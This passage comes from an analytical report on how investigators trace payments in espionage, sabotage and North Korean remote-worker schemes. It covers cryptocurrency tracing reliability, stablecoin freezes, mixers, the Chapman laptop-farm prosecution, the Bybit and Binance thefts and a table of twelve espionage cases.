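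A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The ruling probably does little to show whether the common-input rule is reliable. Index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory* reports that the forensic dispute at the May hearing was about the FBI's comparison of internet addresses, and that most of the argument was about whether the case belonged in Washington.

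Moss's ruling let jurors hear the evidence and decide how much weight it deserved, but it did not supply the missing error rate. The defence was right that there was little independent testing in 2023, and the Delft study came out only after the trial. Still's advice to use tracing only for leads seems too strict where other evidence supports the trace, but an espionage investigator would usually want to work that way. The trace leads to an exchange, whose own records then become the main exhibit.

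The certainty required also depends on the purpose. A weak link may justify asking an exchange a question but not seizing someone's savings. In *SoK*, a review of the assumptions behind these techniques, Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022) considered it unclear whether the results could establish the degree of suspicion the law requires for investigative measures.

### How the ledger compares with cash

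Anyone in the world can see a payment on an open ledger almost immediately, which is not true of a cash payment (Basel Institute on Governance, 2024). The record is also permanent, so an investigator can still read the first bitcoin payments from 2009.

Investigators can read the ledger from any country, so one in Ottawa can follow a payment from Moscow to Virginia without asking another government for help. The investigator may need that help if the trace ends at a foreign exchange that refuses to name its customer.

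Analysts can learn more from old payments as they label more addresses. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the firm's estimate of illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, a year after the firm first published it. Much of the increase came from organisations whose activity the firm had not previously counted as illicit. Similarly, a seizure in 2026 could show an espionage investigator who owned an address that had paid a recruit in 2020.

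Later knowledge can also make earlier decisions look worse than they were. An exchange that accepted the 2020 payment could not have acted on a label that did not exist until 2026. Investigators therefore need to record when they learned of each connection as well as when the money moved.

The ledger does not contain names, so an official who suspects an employee first needs an address and cannot simply search by name, the way the CIA had the Treasury's reports searched for Aldrich Ames. If a recruit has never used a regulated exchange and investigators cannot access the recruit's devices, it may be impossible to identify the recruit from the ledger alone.

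### Freezing stablecoins

Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can block a bitcoin address on the ledger itself. A stablecoin's issuer, however, usually keeps special powers over the program on the ledger that records who holds the coins. To freeze funds, the issuer adds an address to a blocked list. The owner can still see the balance, but the program rejects any attempt to move it. Some issuers can also cancel frozen coins and create replacements for a victim or a government.

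The issuer can freeze coins without knowing who owns the address, so freezing is useful when investigators have traced the money but not identified its owner. An owner who wants the coins back may also have to contact the issuer and explain where the coins came from, which can give investigators their first identification.

A freeze works only if it comes before the money is moved, and a transfer can take seconds. A freeze also warns the owner. An investigator who hopes to find a handler's other recruits may do better to leave the coins unfrozen and watch where they go, at the risk of losing them.

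Freezing the wrong address can harm an innocent person, so the reliability of the trace matters here too. In the $5,000 example, agents who had not yet contacted the exchange would have a 34% chance of having made at least one mistake. Müller and colleagues caution prosecutors and judges about relying on the common-input rule to justify seizing cryptocurrency early.

### Mixers, private currencies and transfers between ledgers

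Some technologies remove information that tracing depends on. The European Union's Innovation Hub for Internal Security told police forces in 2024 that mixers, privacy-focused currencies and secondary networks built on top of a main ledger can complicate their work, according to *Crypto Mixers, Privacy Coins, Layer 2s Complicate Tracing for Law Enforcement* (2024).

A mixer replaces one possible path with many. If the $5,000 had passed through a mixer along with equal sums from 19 other people, the ledger alone would give no reason to favor any of the 20 withdrawals over the others. If the rest of the trace were 66% reliable, the chance of following the correct money to the end would fall to about 3%.

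The 20 withdrawals still form a short list. If one of them reached an account belonging to someone with access to the leaked documents, investigators would have good reason to examine that person further. The match would fall far short of proof, but it would give them more evidence than a payment in banknotes would.

Several recent studies have found ways to shorten such lists. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) applied three tests to activity on three ledgers, one of which looked for addresses used for both deposits and withdrawals. Tippe (2025), in *Unmixing the mix*, sent test transactions through two bitcoin mixers to see what patterns they left. Zavřel, Koutenský and colleagues (2025), in *Tumbling Down the Stairs*, studied a mixer designed to make its transactions look ordinary and identified those transactions by small traits of the wallet software.

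Recognising a mixer's transactions also helps investigators avoid treating all its users as one owner. *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* (2026) reports a 67-fold reduction in the number of complex mixer transactions that researchers could not classify. Classifying these transactions does not identify the people using the mixer.

Analysts may be unable to trace payments in privacy-focused currencies such as Monero, although researchers sometimes discover flaws in the protection later. Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues (2020) note that earlier studies had shown Monero to be traceable until early 2017. Current payments may not be traceable, so investigators may have to rely on seized devices, exchange records or an undercover payer, as in the Navy engineer's case.

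Moving funds between ledgers also creates a gap in the trail, because the payment ends on one ledger and a different currency appears on another. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) describes the rapid growth of exchange services that swap currencies without taking custody of customers' money. Such a service may have no customer file for investigators to request. Investigators can sometimes match the two sides by time and amount, but each match is another inference, and a busy service may have several transactions that plausibly fit.

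Seizing a service's computers can replace these inferences with direct evidence. The Delft researchers obtained a list of BestMixer's true addresses from its records, and a mixer's surviving files may also show which withdrawal belonged to which deposit. Such records may expose payments made years earlier, but investigators cannot count on getting them.

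## How North Korea's remote workers and laundered funds were traced

Police seldom seize a mixer's records. They more often make progress where money passes through an employer, a bank or a helper with a home address. In the best documented example, North Korea's government has sent thousands of skilled computer workers abroad to get remote jobs under other people's names. The state takes most of their earnings. Fortune (2025) gives a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year.

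A worker, often based in China or Russia, applies for a job using a stolen, borrowed or false identity. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper plugs it in and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the worker appears to be in the United States. Investigators call a home full of such computers a laptop farm. The wages go into an account in the helper's name or the false one, and other helpers move the money abroad. Some employers, including firms that develop blockchain software, pay in stablecoins, so those wages are recorded on a public ledger from the start.

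The jobs also give workers access to company systems, and some have stolen data and demanded money for it. According to Sherwood News, the scheme's main difficulty is getting the workers' pay home, because North Korea is cut off from the global financial system.

### The Chapman case

Christina Chapman was living in a trailer in Minnesota, without running water, when a supposed foreign company contacted her online. She did badly in a coding test, but the company offered her a job as its North American representative. From October 2020 to October 2023 she hosted laptops, handled the remote workers' paperwork and received their wages in her own bank accounts. She moved to a house near Phoenix, Arizona, and travelled to Japan to follow a boy band. She may have thought at first that the work was legitimate, but later wrote that she could go to federal prison for it.

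The first lead came from a company that found discrepancies in a remote employee's addresses while reviewing its hiring, the FBI agent Joe Hooper explains in AARP's podcast episode *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*. The employee seemed to have two LinkedIn profiles, and the one tied to the job looked superficial. The FBI obtained records showing that the company's equipment had gone to an address that did not match the employee's. A large amount of other equipment was going there too. Chapman had also posted a TikTok video showing rows of open laptops on metal shelves.

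Agents searched Chapman's house in October 2023 and took more than 90 laptops. She had attached notes giving the company and identity that went with each one. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

The known scale of the scheme grew during the case. When prosecutors announced the charges in May 2024, they put the workers' earnings at $6.8 million or more. When Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, the figure was more than $17.1 million, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme*. By the final count, the scheme involved 309 American companies, two international companies and 68 stolen identities. The $17.1 million, earned over three years, is about 1% to 2% of what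 the United Nations estimates all North Korea's remote workers bring in over the same length of time.

Chapman admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July 2025 Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. He ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 meant for the North Koreans and to pay another $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help. Together these sums come to about 2.7% of the workers' earnings. The government had also seized wages from more than 19 workers, so it may have recovered more, but most of the money was probably gone.

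### What employers, banks and platforms missed

Each employer saw only its own worker, while the signs that gave the scheme away were in records that covered many workers at once.

| Record | Who held it | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment deliveries | Delivery companies | Many employers' laptops going to one house |
| Wage deposits | Chapman's banks | Several people's pay entering one person's account |
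| Reported wages | The IRS and the Social Security Administration | One identity with jobs at several companies |
| Account activity | Freelance platforms | One person operating many accounts |

The workers used 68 identities at 309 American companies, an average of about 4.5 employers per identity. Having several employers would have been weak evidence on its own, since many honest people change jobs or hold two. It would have been much harder to explain why several such people shared a bank account and a delivery address.

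Employers reported wages to tax authorities under the names of real people who had never received the money, which created false tax liabilities for more than 70 of them. Fortune (2025) reported shortly before the sentencing that one victim could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number. The victim's complaint would have been a useful lead if someone had asked which company was paying the wages and where the money went.

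Employers had some chances to notice, such as when the address on a job application differed from the one given for the laptop, as it did in the case that reached Hooper. But the workers often found jobs through staffing companies, so the business using a worker had not necessarily checked the documents itself. During the pandemic, the government had also relaxed its requirement that employers inspect identity papers in person.

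Workers linked to Chapman tried three times to get jobs at two government agencies, which WYSU (2025), a public radio station, names as Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service. All three attempts failed, although an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company hired workers from the same group. Stricter vetting at the agencies may explain the difference, but three attempts are too few to be sure.

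Freelance platforms had a different problem, because people were buying and selling accounts. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024) describes a complaint against Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian accused of creating accounts under false identities and selling them to overseas workers. He allegedly managed as many as 871 identities and supplied accounts at three freelance platforms and three money transmitters. Platforms therefore need to check identities after accounts open as well, by comparing the supposed owner with the person who logs in and the account that receives the pay.

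Prosecutors said Didenko's laptop farms in California, Tennessee and Virginia held 79 computers. His customers connected his network to Chapman's. One asked him to send a laptop to Chapman's house, and CNN (2024) reports that he shipped one to a person who gave Chapman's name. Investigators who find one farm may therefore find others by tracing its deliveries.

### The $7.74 million forfeiture

In June 2025 the government tried to take ownership of money that had moved much further along the laundering route. The Justice Department's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against More Than $7.74 Million* alleges that North Korean workers at blockchain companies and elsewhere were paid in stablecoins, then moved the money in small amounts, between blockchains and through accounts with fictitious owners. Some of it allegedly went to Kim Sang Man, head of a company under North Korea's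 defence ministry, who passed it to Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of the country's Foreign Trade Bank.

The case grew out of Sim's indictment in April 2023, and the authorities first froze the funds in connection with that indictment. The Justice Department had charged him with conspiring with the workers, and separately with using cryptocurrency traders to turn stolen funds into goods for North Korea. In its announcements, the department did not explain what first led agents to him. He was important because many of the workers' small wage payments converged on him, and following thousands of them one by one would be slow.

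The government filed the forfeiture complaint more than two years after the indictment. This kind of lawsuit is against the property itself, so prosecutors don't have to arrest or convict Sim. A judge still has to decide who owns the money, but the freeze keeps it from North Korea in the meantime.

An FBI official called this one of the bureau's first successes in seizing the workers' money before North Korea could use it, but SecurityWeek's *US Seeks Forfeiture of $7.74M in Cryptocurrency* reports that Sim allegedly received more than $24 million from such schemes. Even if all the frozen money came from that sum, the government stopped less than a third of it.

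The Justice Department accused a group, in an indictment announced in January 2025, of obtaining work from at least 64 American companies. Ten of those companies paid at least $866,255, and the defendants allegedly sent most of it through one Chinese bank account. Using a single account makes the money easier to follow, but American agents cannot simply order a bank in China to freeze the account.

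### Raids and sanctions since Chapman

Prosecutors have kept pursuing the American helpers, who are much easier to arrest than workers in China or Russia. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Woman Sentenced to 8.5 Years* (2025) reports that a set of actions in June 2025 targeted 29 laptop farms in 16 states, 29 financial accounts and 21 websites. In one related case, the Justice Department said the defendants had compromised the identities of more than 80 Americans.

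The scheme continued, and in September 2026 agents seized 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). The government also arrested two Americans, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, whom it accused of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) treats the raids and the charges against 14 people as one operation, but the Justice Department did not answer Greig's question about whether the two were connected.

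The Texas homes held fewer than five devices each on average, compared with more than 90 at Chapman's. If helpers are now hosting fewer machines, their addresses will stand out less in delivery records. But the North Koreans would then need more helpers, any of whom could make a mistake or talk to the FBI.

Converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money is another weak point. In October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two Russians, Ilya Boykov and Vitold Obertas, for allegedly laundering about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that they are accused of handling the earnings of workers based in Russia. By sanctioning them, the Treasury warned banks and exchanges not to deal with them, but this does not recover the roughly $7 million.

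### Bybit: visible but out of reach

North Korea also steals cryptocurrency, in sums far larger than its workers could earn. On 21 February 2025, hackers took nearly $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum ledger, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*.

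Knowing who had the money did little to get it back. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, valued the stolen funds at $1.4 billion and said that 68.57% (about $960 million) remained traceable, 27.59% (about $386 million) had "gone dark" and 3.84% (about $54 million) had been frozen.

"Traceable" here meant that analysts could see which addresses held the coins. Ether, like bitcoin, has no issuer that can freeze it, so while the thieves kept the coins in their own wallets, investigators could only watch and wait for the coins to reach a business able and willing to freeze them.

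Public attribution also has little effect on a government already under heavy sanctions. North Korea's hackers can keep working after the FBI identifies them, whereas an employee in Virginia whose name turns up in an exchange's records may go to prison.

### Binance: a faster freeze

In a larger theft, on about 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole some $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Secret Service investigators began identifying and freezing funds within minutes, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). By 12 November cryptocurrency platforms had frozen $2.7 billion, of which the government had seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion. ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) also gives this figure. By 23 November the United States had helped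 to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion.

| | Money involved | Stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' wages sent to Sim | More than $24 million | $7.74 million | Less than a third |
| Bybit theft, after two months | $1.4 billion | About $54 million | 3.8% |
| Binance theft, after less than four weeks | About $6.3 billion | More than $2.9 billion | About 46% |

The type of currency probably explains part of the difference. The government has filed to forfeit more than $1.1 billion of the Binance money, which *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto* (Casiano, 2026) identifies as USDC, a stablecoin that its issuer can freeze. Nearly all the Bybit money was in a currency that no issuer could freeze. Speed also mattered, and two thefts are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

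Even this much better result left about $3.4 billion unfrozen, more than twice what Bybit lost. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reported that TraderTraitor was still laundering it in mid-November. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told the same outlet that the group usually hands stolen funds straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. North Korea then already has its share, and even a perfect trace of the coins may lead to the launderers' customers instead. The tracing firm Elliptic also found that the launderers were using specially created tokens to avoid a direct transfer between the sending and receiving wallets.

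### When the money flows towards the sponsor

A handler normally sends money to a recruit. In the remote work scheme, money flows from employers through workers to the North Korean state. Looking for unexplained wealth among the workers makes little sense, because they have to give up most of their pay and may be in China.

Chapman, however, was a recruit in the ordinary sense, because she did tasks for people who paid her. She earned $176,850 over three years, or about $59,000 a year, roughly what an office job might pay. The money changed her life, but it would have given a neighbour no particular reason to suspect that a foreign government was involved. If she took her fees out of the wages passing through her accounts, her bank statements would have shown American companies as the source. An investigator looking only for money from North Korea would have missed her, but asking why she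 was receiving other people's wages would have produced a strong lead.

Investigators can trace people through a shared account whether it collects money or pays it out. Sim collected money from many workers, and a handler may pay many recruits from one wallet, so identifying one account can expose people whose own payments look unremarkable. Helpers who convert money are useful to investigators for the same reason, particularly if they live where police can reach them.

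Freezing funds is more valuable against a sponsor that wants revenue than against one that wants secrets. It keeps North Korea from spending the money, whereas blocking a $5,000 payment to a spy costs the sponsor very little.

Investigators looking for a paid spy are also less likely to get a complaint from the payer, because a handler has good reason to keep quiet, as does a knowing recruit. The companies that hired North Koreans, by contrast, had been deceived, and one of them called the FBI.

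## Spies and saboteurs paid by electronic transfer, cryptocurrency or cash since 2015

Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer, offered to sell submarine secrets to a foreign government, which gave his package to the FBI. His case is one of twelve in the table, which covers arrests and charges from 2017 to 2026. The two cases marked "alleged" have not come to trial.

| Recruit | Sponsor | Task | Sum | Form of payment | First lead | Role of the financial evidence |
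|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Mallory, former CIA officer | China | Sell classified documents | $25,000 | Cash, at least in part | Undeclared cash at an airport | Started the case |
| Ron Hansen, former defence intelligence officer | China | Attend conferences, later buy secrets | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Cash, wires, Visa cards | Not public | Widened the case and added charges |
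| Jerry Chun Shing Lee, former CIA officer | China | Supply CIA information | Not public | Probably cash | Reported loss of CIA sources | Confirmed suspicion |
| Korbein Schultz, Army analyst | Probably China | Sell military documents | $42,000 | Payments from abroad | Not public | Showed that he was selling |
| Jinchao Wei, Navy sailor | China | Sell ship manuals and photographs | Over $12,000 | Payments from abroad | Not public | Showed that he was selling |
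| Jonathan Toebbe, Navy engineer | None: the FBI posed as one | Sell submarine secrets | $100,000 | Monero | A foreign government told the FBI | Built trust in an undercover operation |
| Dylan Earl, British arsonist | Russia | Burn a warehouse | Unclear | Unclear | The fire | Minor |
| Laken Pavan, Canadian teenager | Russia | Spy in Europe | A few hundred dollars | Bitcoin | He gave himself up | Led to a larger wallet |
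| Israelis recruited by Iran | Iran | Graffiti, photographs, planned killings | From small fees to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Cash and cryptocurrency | Mostly not public | Confirmed tasks |
| Two recruits in a New York indictment (alleged) | Russia | Surveillance | $200 paid, up to $1,500 promised | Not public | Not public | Offers of money are part of the charges |
| Liren Lai and Yuance Chen | China | Arrange a payment, gather information | About $10,000 for someone else | Cash in a locker | Not public | Showed the work they did |
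| Igor D'iu (alleged) | Russia | Follow defence company staff | $18,000 found | Cash found at home | Apparently a 911 call | Supports the claim of outside funding |

### Mallory's cash at the airport

Kevin Mallory's case is the only one in the table publicly known to have begun with the discovery of money. In April 2017 he flew into Chicago from Shanghai with his son, and customs officers found $16,500 he had not declared. The Associated Press' *Ex-CIA officer gets 20 years for spying for China* describes this as the moment his scheme began to unravel. According to Fox News, officers had picked him at random for an extra check.

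If officers chose Mallory for a search at random, the FBI was lucky. Suppose, for illustration, that officers search one in 50 returning travellers. Someone who makes two trips, as Mallory did that spring, has about a 4% chance of being searched at least once, compared with about 55% for someone who makes 40 trips. Random border checks are therefore much more likely to catch a recruit who repeatedly travels to collect cash than one who makes only a couple of trips.

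The $16,500 was about two-thirds of what Mallory received, but it did not show who had paid him or why. Mallory gave investigators evidence of both when, in voluntary interviews, he let the FBI examine a Samsung phone from his Chinese contact. To his surprise, it displayed their old messages, including one in which he had written, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid."

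The rest of the case concerned documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage* describes a hidden memory card containing eight documents and video of Mallory scanning classified papers at a FedEx shop. FBI analysts concluded that he had prepared at least five documents to send and had sent at least two. A jury convicted him in 2018, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

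Mallory's clearance ended in October 2012, more than four years before the payments. His consent to financial checks had lapsed by the time he was paid, so routine vetting no longer covered him. Hansen and Lee had also left government work before the payments attributed to them. Foreign services have reason to approach such people, who still know secrets and useful colleagues but may no longer have a steady income.

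### Hansen's trips and deposits

Investigators learned a lot from the finances of Ron Hansen, a recruit who brought in money through several channels for years. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Felony Complaint* (2018), an FBI agent calculated that Hansen had received at least $800,000 from China since May 2013. He had made 40 trips there in that time.

He was not obviously rich. His only steady income was a military pension of about $1,900 a month, and he reported less than $40,000 a year to the tax authorities. He owed $150,000 to $200,000 in unsecured debt and eventually borrowed against his relatives' credit cards. One of his companies claimed a loss of more than $1.1 million in 2014. A credit check would have shown him in financial trouble the whole time the money was arriving, because much of it went into struggling businesses.

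On 9 July 2014 Hansen landed in Detroit with $19,222 and did not declare it until he realised that officers were about to search him. He then began declaring cash regularly, which gave investigators a dated record of the amounts he carried. They compared this record with deposits in his and a relative's accounts.

| Return from China | Cash disclosed at the border | Later cash deposits listed |
|---|---|---|
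| 9 July 2014 | $19,222 | $14,300 |
| 16 April 2015 | $30,040 | $18,300 |
| 26 July 2015 | $20,700 | $17,308 |
| 14 December 2015 | $53,000 | $27,300 |
| **Total** | **$122,962** | **$77,208** |

The listed deposits account for 63% of the cash. Hansen may have spent the rest, and the FBI agent did not list every transaction. The evidence is still stronger in one respect than the match between Aldrich Ames's deposits and his lunches. The CIA had to infer that Ames's cash came from the man he met at those lunches, whereas Hansen had stated on forms that he brought his cash from abroad.

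The forms did not prove that a spy service had paid him. Hansen had a real business selling computer forensic equipment in China, and he told officers that the cash came from sales. But in March 2015 he told the FBI that he had no surplus stock left. When he arrived with $53,000 that December, he said he had sold a server but could produce no paperwork.

He later told a colleague that Chinese intelligence "grossly overpaid" him for products. If so, some of the sales were genuine, and the payment for spying was hidden in the price. An investigator who only confirmed that a server had changed hands might have cleared him, so it would have been better to check what the server was worth.

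Hansen grew tired of questions at airports, and in July 2016 he told customs officers that he would rather pay a 3% fee to receive money through Visa cards. More than $200,000 from Chinese bank cards then passed through his company's card-processing account. This spared him some interviews but left far more evidence than cash would have. An associate in Beijing emailed him and an accountant about each sum, with subject lines such as "Ron's money", and the card processor and the banks had their own records.

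The FBI had opened its inquiry in 2014, but the complaint does not give the reason. The Detroit search may have been the first lead, or the FBI may already have been interested in him. In 2015 he met agents nine times, offered to work as a double agent, and told them that two Chinese officers had proposed $300,000 a year for "consulting services". The decisive help came from a serving Defense Intelligence Agency officer whom Hansen approached in May 2016. The officer reported him and became an FBI source. Hansen told the source that Chinese intelligence always paid him in cash, which he gave to his associates to wire home. That statement tied the transfers to Chinese intelligence, which the bank records could not do.

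Agents arrested him in June 2018 on his way to a flight to China, after he had studied secret documents that the source brought him. Prosecutors charged him with attempted espionage, three counts of cash smuggling and eight of structuring. He pleaded guilty only to attempted espionage, and the judge dismissed the other counts and sentenced him to ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Officer Convicted of Attempted Espionage Sentenced to 10 Years*.

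The $800,000 figure covers money that came from China, though it is often treated as his pay for spying. In his plea, he admitted receiving "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for information. He also dated his recruitment to early 2014, months after the first deposits on the FBI's list. Some of the early money may have come from ordinary business, or the relationship may have started sooner than he admitted.

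### Lee, Schultz and Wei

Much less is known about payments to Jerry Chun Shing Lee. Insight Monitor reports that Chinese officers offered him money and that people believe his information helped China break up the CIA's network there. Lee made unexplained cash deposits, which were consistent with that suspicion but could not show which secrets he had sold, if any. The deposits came several years before his arrest in 2018. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to 19 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*.

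Korbein Schultz was a serving Army intelligence analyst when someone claiming to be a client from a consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work platform and asked for analysis of American military plans. Schultz sent dozens of sensitive documents and received about $42,000 in 14 payments. Insight Monitor says his contact was believed to live in Hong Kong and attributes Schultz's conduct to money worries. He pleaded guilty in August 2024 and was later sentenced to seven years in prison.

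In 2022, a Chinese intelligence officer approached Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the amphibious assault ship USS *Essex*, on social media. The officer paid him more than $12,000 over about 18 months for manuals, photographs and other information. That is roughly $670 a month, about what a part-time job might pay. Prosecutors relied heavily on his messages and calls with the officer. A jury convicted him of espionage in August 2025, and a judge later sentenced him to nearly 17 years in prison.

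The amounts these men were paid are a poor guide to how severely the courts punished them. Wei received the least money of the three but the longest sentence, more than twice as long as Schultz's and much longer than Hansen's.

### The FBI's payments to Jonathan Toebbe

Toebbe worked on nuclear propulsion for the Navy. In April 2020 he posted a package of restricted documents to a foreign government, with instructions for contacting him secretly. In December that government gave the package to the FBI's representative in its country. Press reports later identified the country as Brazil, after Insight Monitor had mentioned speculation that it was France.

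An FBI agent posing as a foreign official began writing to Toebbe by encrypted email. Toebbe did not want to meet and worried that his correspondent might be an American investigator. He asked for $100,000 in Monero and eventually proposed a series of deliveries worth $5 million.

The FBI arranged for a signal at the foreign country's building in Washington over a holiday weekend in May 2021 to convince Toebbe that his correspondent had official backing. In June it sent him $10,000 as a gesture of good faith. Toebbe then left a memory card hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich at a dead drop in West Virginia. After the FBI paid another $20,000, he sent the key to decrypt the files on the card.

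He made a second delivery in Pennsylvania. In August he left a third card in Virginia, inside a chewing gum packet, and received $70,000 before sending the key. His wife, Diana, kept lookout at some of the drops. Agents arrested the couple that October after a fourth delivery. Both pleaded guilty, but the judge rejected their first plea agreements as too lenient. Jonathan was eventually sentenced to more than 19 years in prison and Diana to almost 22.

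The FBI made these payments itself, as it had with Earl Pitts in the 1990s, so it already knew where the money came from. After the June and August drops, Toebbe sent a decryption key only once he had been paid, which showed that he was selling the files.

Toebbe's plea agreement required him to help officials recover the money, which suggests that even the payer could not be sure of being able to trace the cryptocurrency.

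### Saboteurs and spies recruited online

Handlers used to spend months getting to know a recruit, but many now send a stranger a small task over a messaging service. In the European sabotage cases, the damage or the recruit's own mistakes are usually discovered before the payment is.

Dylan Earl, a young man from Leicestershire, used Telegram to offer help to people linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. He recruited others, who in March 2024 set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. In messages used in court, his handler complained that he had acted without approval and was reluctant to pay him. Anyone looking for a large Russian payment after the fire might therefore have found nothing.

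Earl also dealt in cocaine, which gave him another source of cash. The messages connected him to Wagner far more clearly than his finances could have. He admitted the arson and offences under Britain's National Security Act, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years.

Laken Pavan, a 17-year-old from Canada, travelled to Russian-occupied Donetsk in 2024. Russian intelligence recruited him there and sent him to Europe. He surrendered to police in Warsaw that May, and a Polish court sentenced him to 20 months in prison. He had received only a few hundred dollars in bitcoin, but specialists who examined the payments for Reuters traced them to a much larger wallet.

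That wallet might belong to a Russian service that pays many recruits, or to a trading business with thousands of unrelated customers.

Iranian handlers have recruited dozens of Israelis since 2024, often on Telegram, for tasks that begin with graffiti or photographs. Israeli prosecutors accuse a group of seven from northern Israel of carrying out about 600 tasks over two years. According to press reports, they were paid about $300,000, or about $500 a task, some of it in cryptocurrency. Moti Maman, a businessman in his seventies, met Iranian officials in person. He asked for $1 million in advance to take part in an assassination, received €5,000, and was later sentenced to ten years in prison.

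### The prices in the New York indictment

American prosecutors announced the most detailed set of prices in September 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2026) accuses five people of working since at least 2024 for a Russian network that recruited outsiders to watch and kill dissidents. All five remain at large, so no court has tested the allegations.

intelNews' *US indicts members of Russian spy cell for plotting assassinations* (2026) gives the sums.

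| Alleged task | Sum | What allegedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a dissident in Lithuania | $200 | The recruit received it |
| Kill the dissident in Lithuania | $25,000 | The recruit declined |
| Photograph and film places in the United States | $1,000 to $1,500 | The network promised it |
| Kill a dissident in the United States | $40,000 | The recruit declined |

The network first recruited an American living in Vilnius, then a Venezuelan living in the New York area, whom it allegedly approached through a fellow Venezuelan in Russia. The Insider's *Russian agents plotted assassinations in U.S. and Europe* (2026) reports that the network used code, calling surveillance measuring "the plot of land" and the killing "construction". After the American refused to kill anyone, the network allegedly offered him a "simpler job", such as setting fire to a warehouse or an electrical substation.

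In Lithuania, a recruit was offered 125 times as much for murder as for surveillance. The small surveillance payment may have been meant to test whether the recruit would follow instructions. If so, it mattered much more to an investigator than its size suggests, because it came before the offer for murder.

Money also plays a different role in these charges than in an espionage charge, which does not require payment. All five defendants are charged with conspiring to finance terrorism, and three are also charged with conspiring to commit murder for hire. A promise of payment is enough for murder for hire, so prosecutors could use a message offering $40,000 even though the recruit turned it down and no money was transferred.

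Handlers have reportedly paid recruits found online as little as £10 for graffiti, and they have offered up to tens of thousands of dollars for murder. But most completed payments seem to be at the lower end of this range, since handlers offer the largest sums for acts that recruits often refuse or fail to carry out.

### Cash in California

Two recent cases near San Francisco suggest that online recruitment and cryptocurrency have not replaced banknotes. In October 2026 Liren Lai and Yuance Chen each received 30 months in prison for acting as agents of China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People's Republic* (2026) describes how, in January 2022, they arranged a payment of about $10,000 for national security information. While they were in China, people in the United States left a backpack of cash for them in a locker at a recreation centre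 in Livermore.

The drop needed at least two organisers and a courier, any of whom could have left messages about it. Lai and Chen also gathered information on military personnel and helped look for recruits, so the payment was only part of the case against them.

Igor D'iu, a Russian who allegedly entered the United States illegally in the summer of 2026, is awaiting trial. Miller reports in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* that handlers recruited him and sent him instructions, equipment and money through Telegram. Prosecutors say they told him to photograph the laptops of employees of a defence technology company in Palo Alto. On 3 September he allegedly followed one employee for nearly 30 miles, until she called 911 and drove to a police station.

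Agents searched D'iu's home in October and found roughly $18,000 in cash, two Russian passports and forged identity documents. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI affidavit behind the arrest, Wong (2026) wrote that D'iu had received "significant resources" for his work. The cash fits that claim but does not show who sent it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone paid him, because the law defines a foreign agent as someone who agrees to act under a foreign government's direction or control. The Telegram instructions are therefore likely to matter more than the money.

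Much larger cash payments continue too. Insight Monitor reports that a German intelligence officer accused of passing secrets to Russia received at least €400,000 in cash, as did another man in the plot.

### How often money came first

Money supplied the first lead in one of the twelve cases, Mallory's. In five others the lead appears to have come from elsewhere: the loss of CIA sources, a foreign government, a fire, a surrender and an emergency call. The authorities have not explained publicly how the remaining six began, so the number that started with money could be anywhere from one to seven.

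The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range. A transfer of a few hundred dollars gives a bank little reason to suspect espionage, and prosecutors in the cases with known origins usually started with a person or an event. But agencies have good reason to hide a successful method. The sample also includes only cases with some public information about payment, so it may exaggerate how useful money was to investigators.

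Mallory's case began with a physical search at an airport. None of the twelve cases is publicly known to have begun with a bank's suspicious activity report, a clearance check or a cryptocurrency trace.

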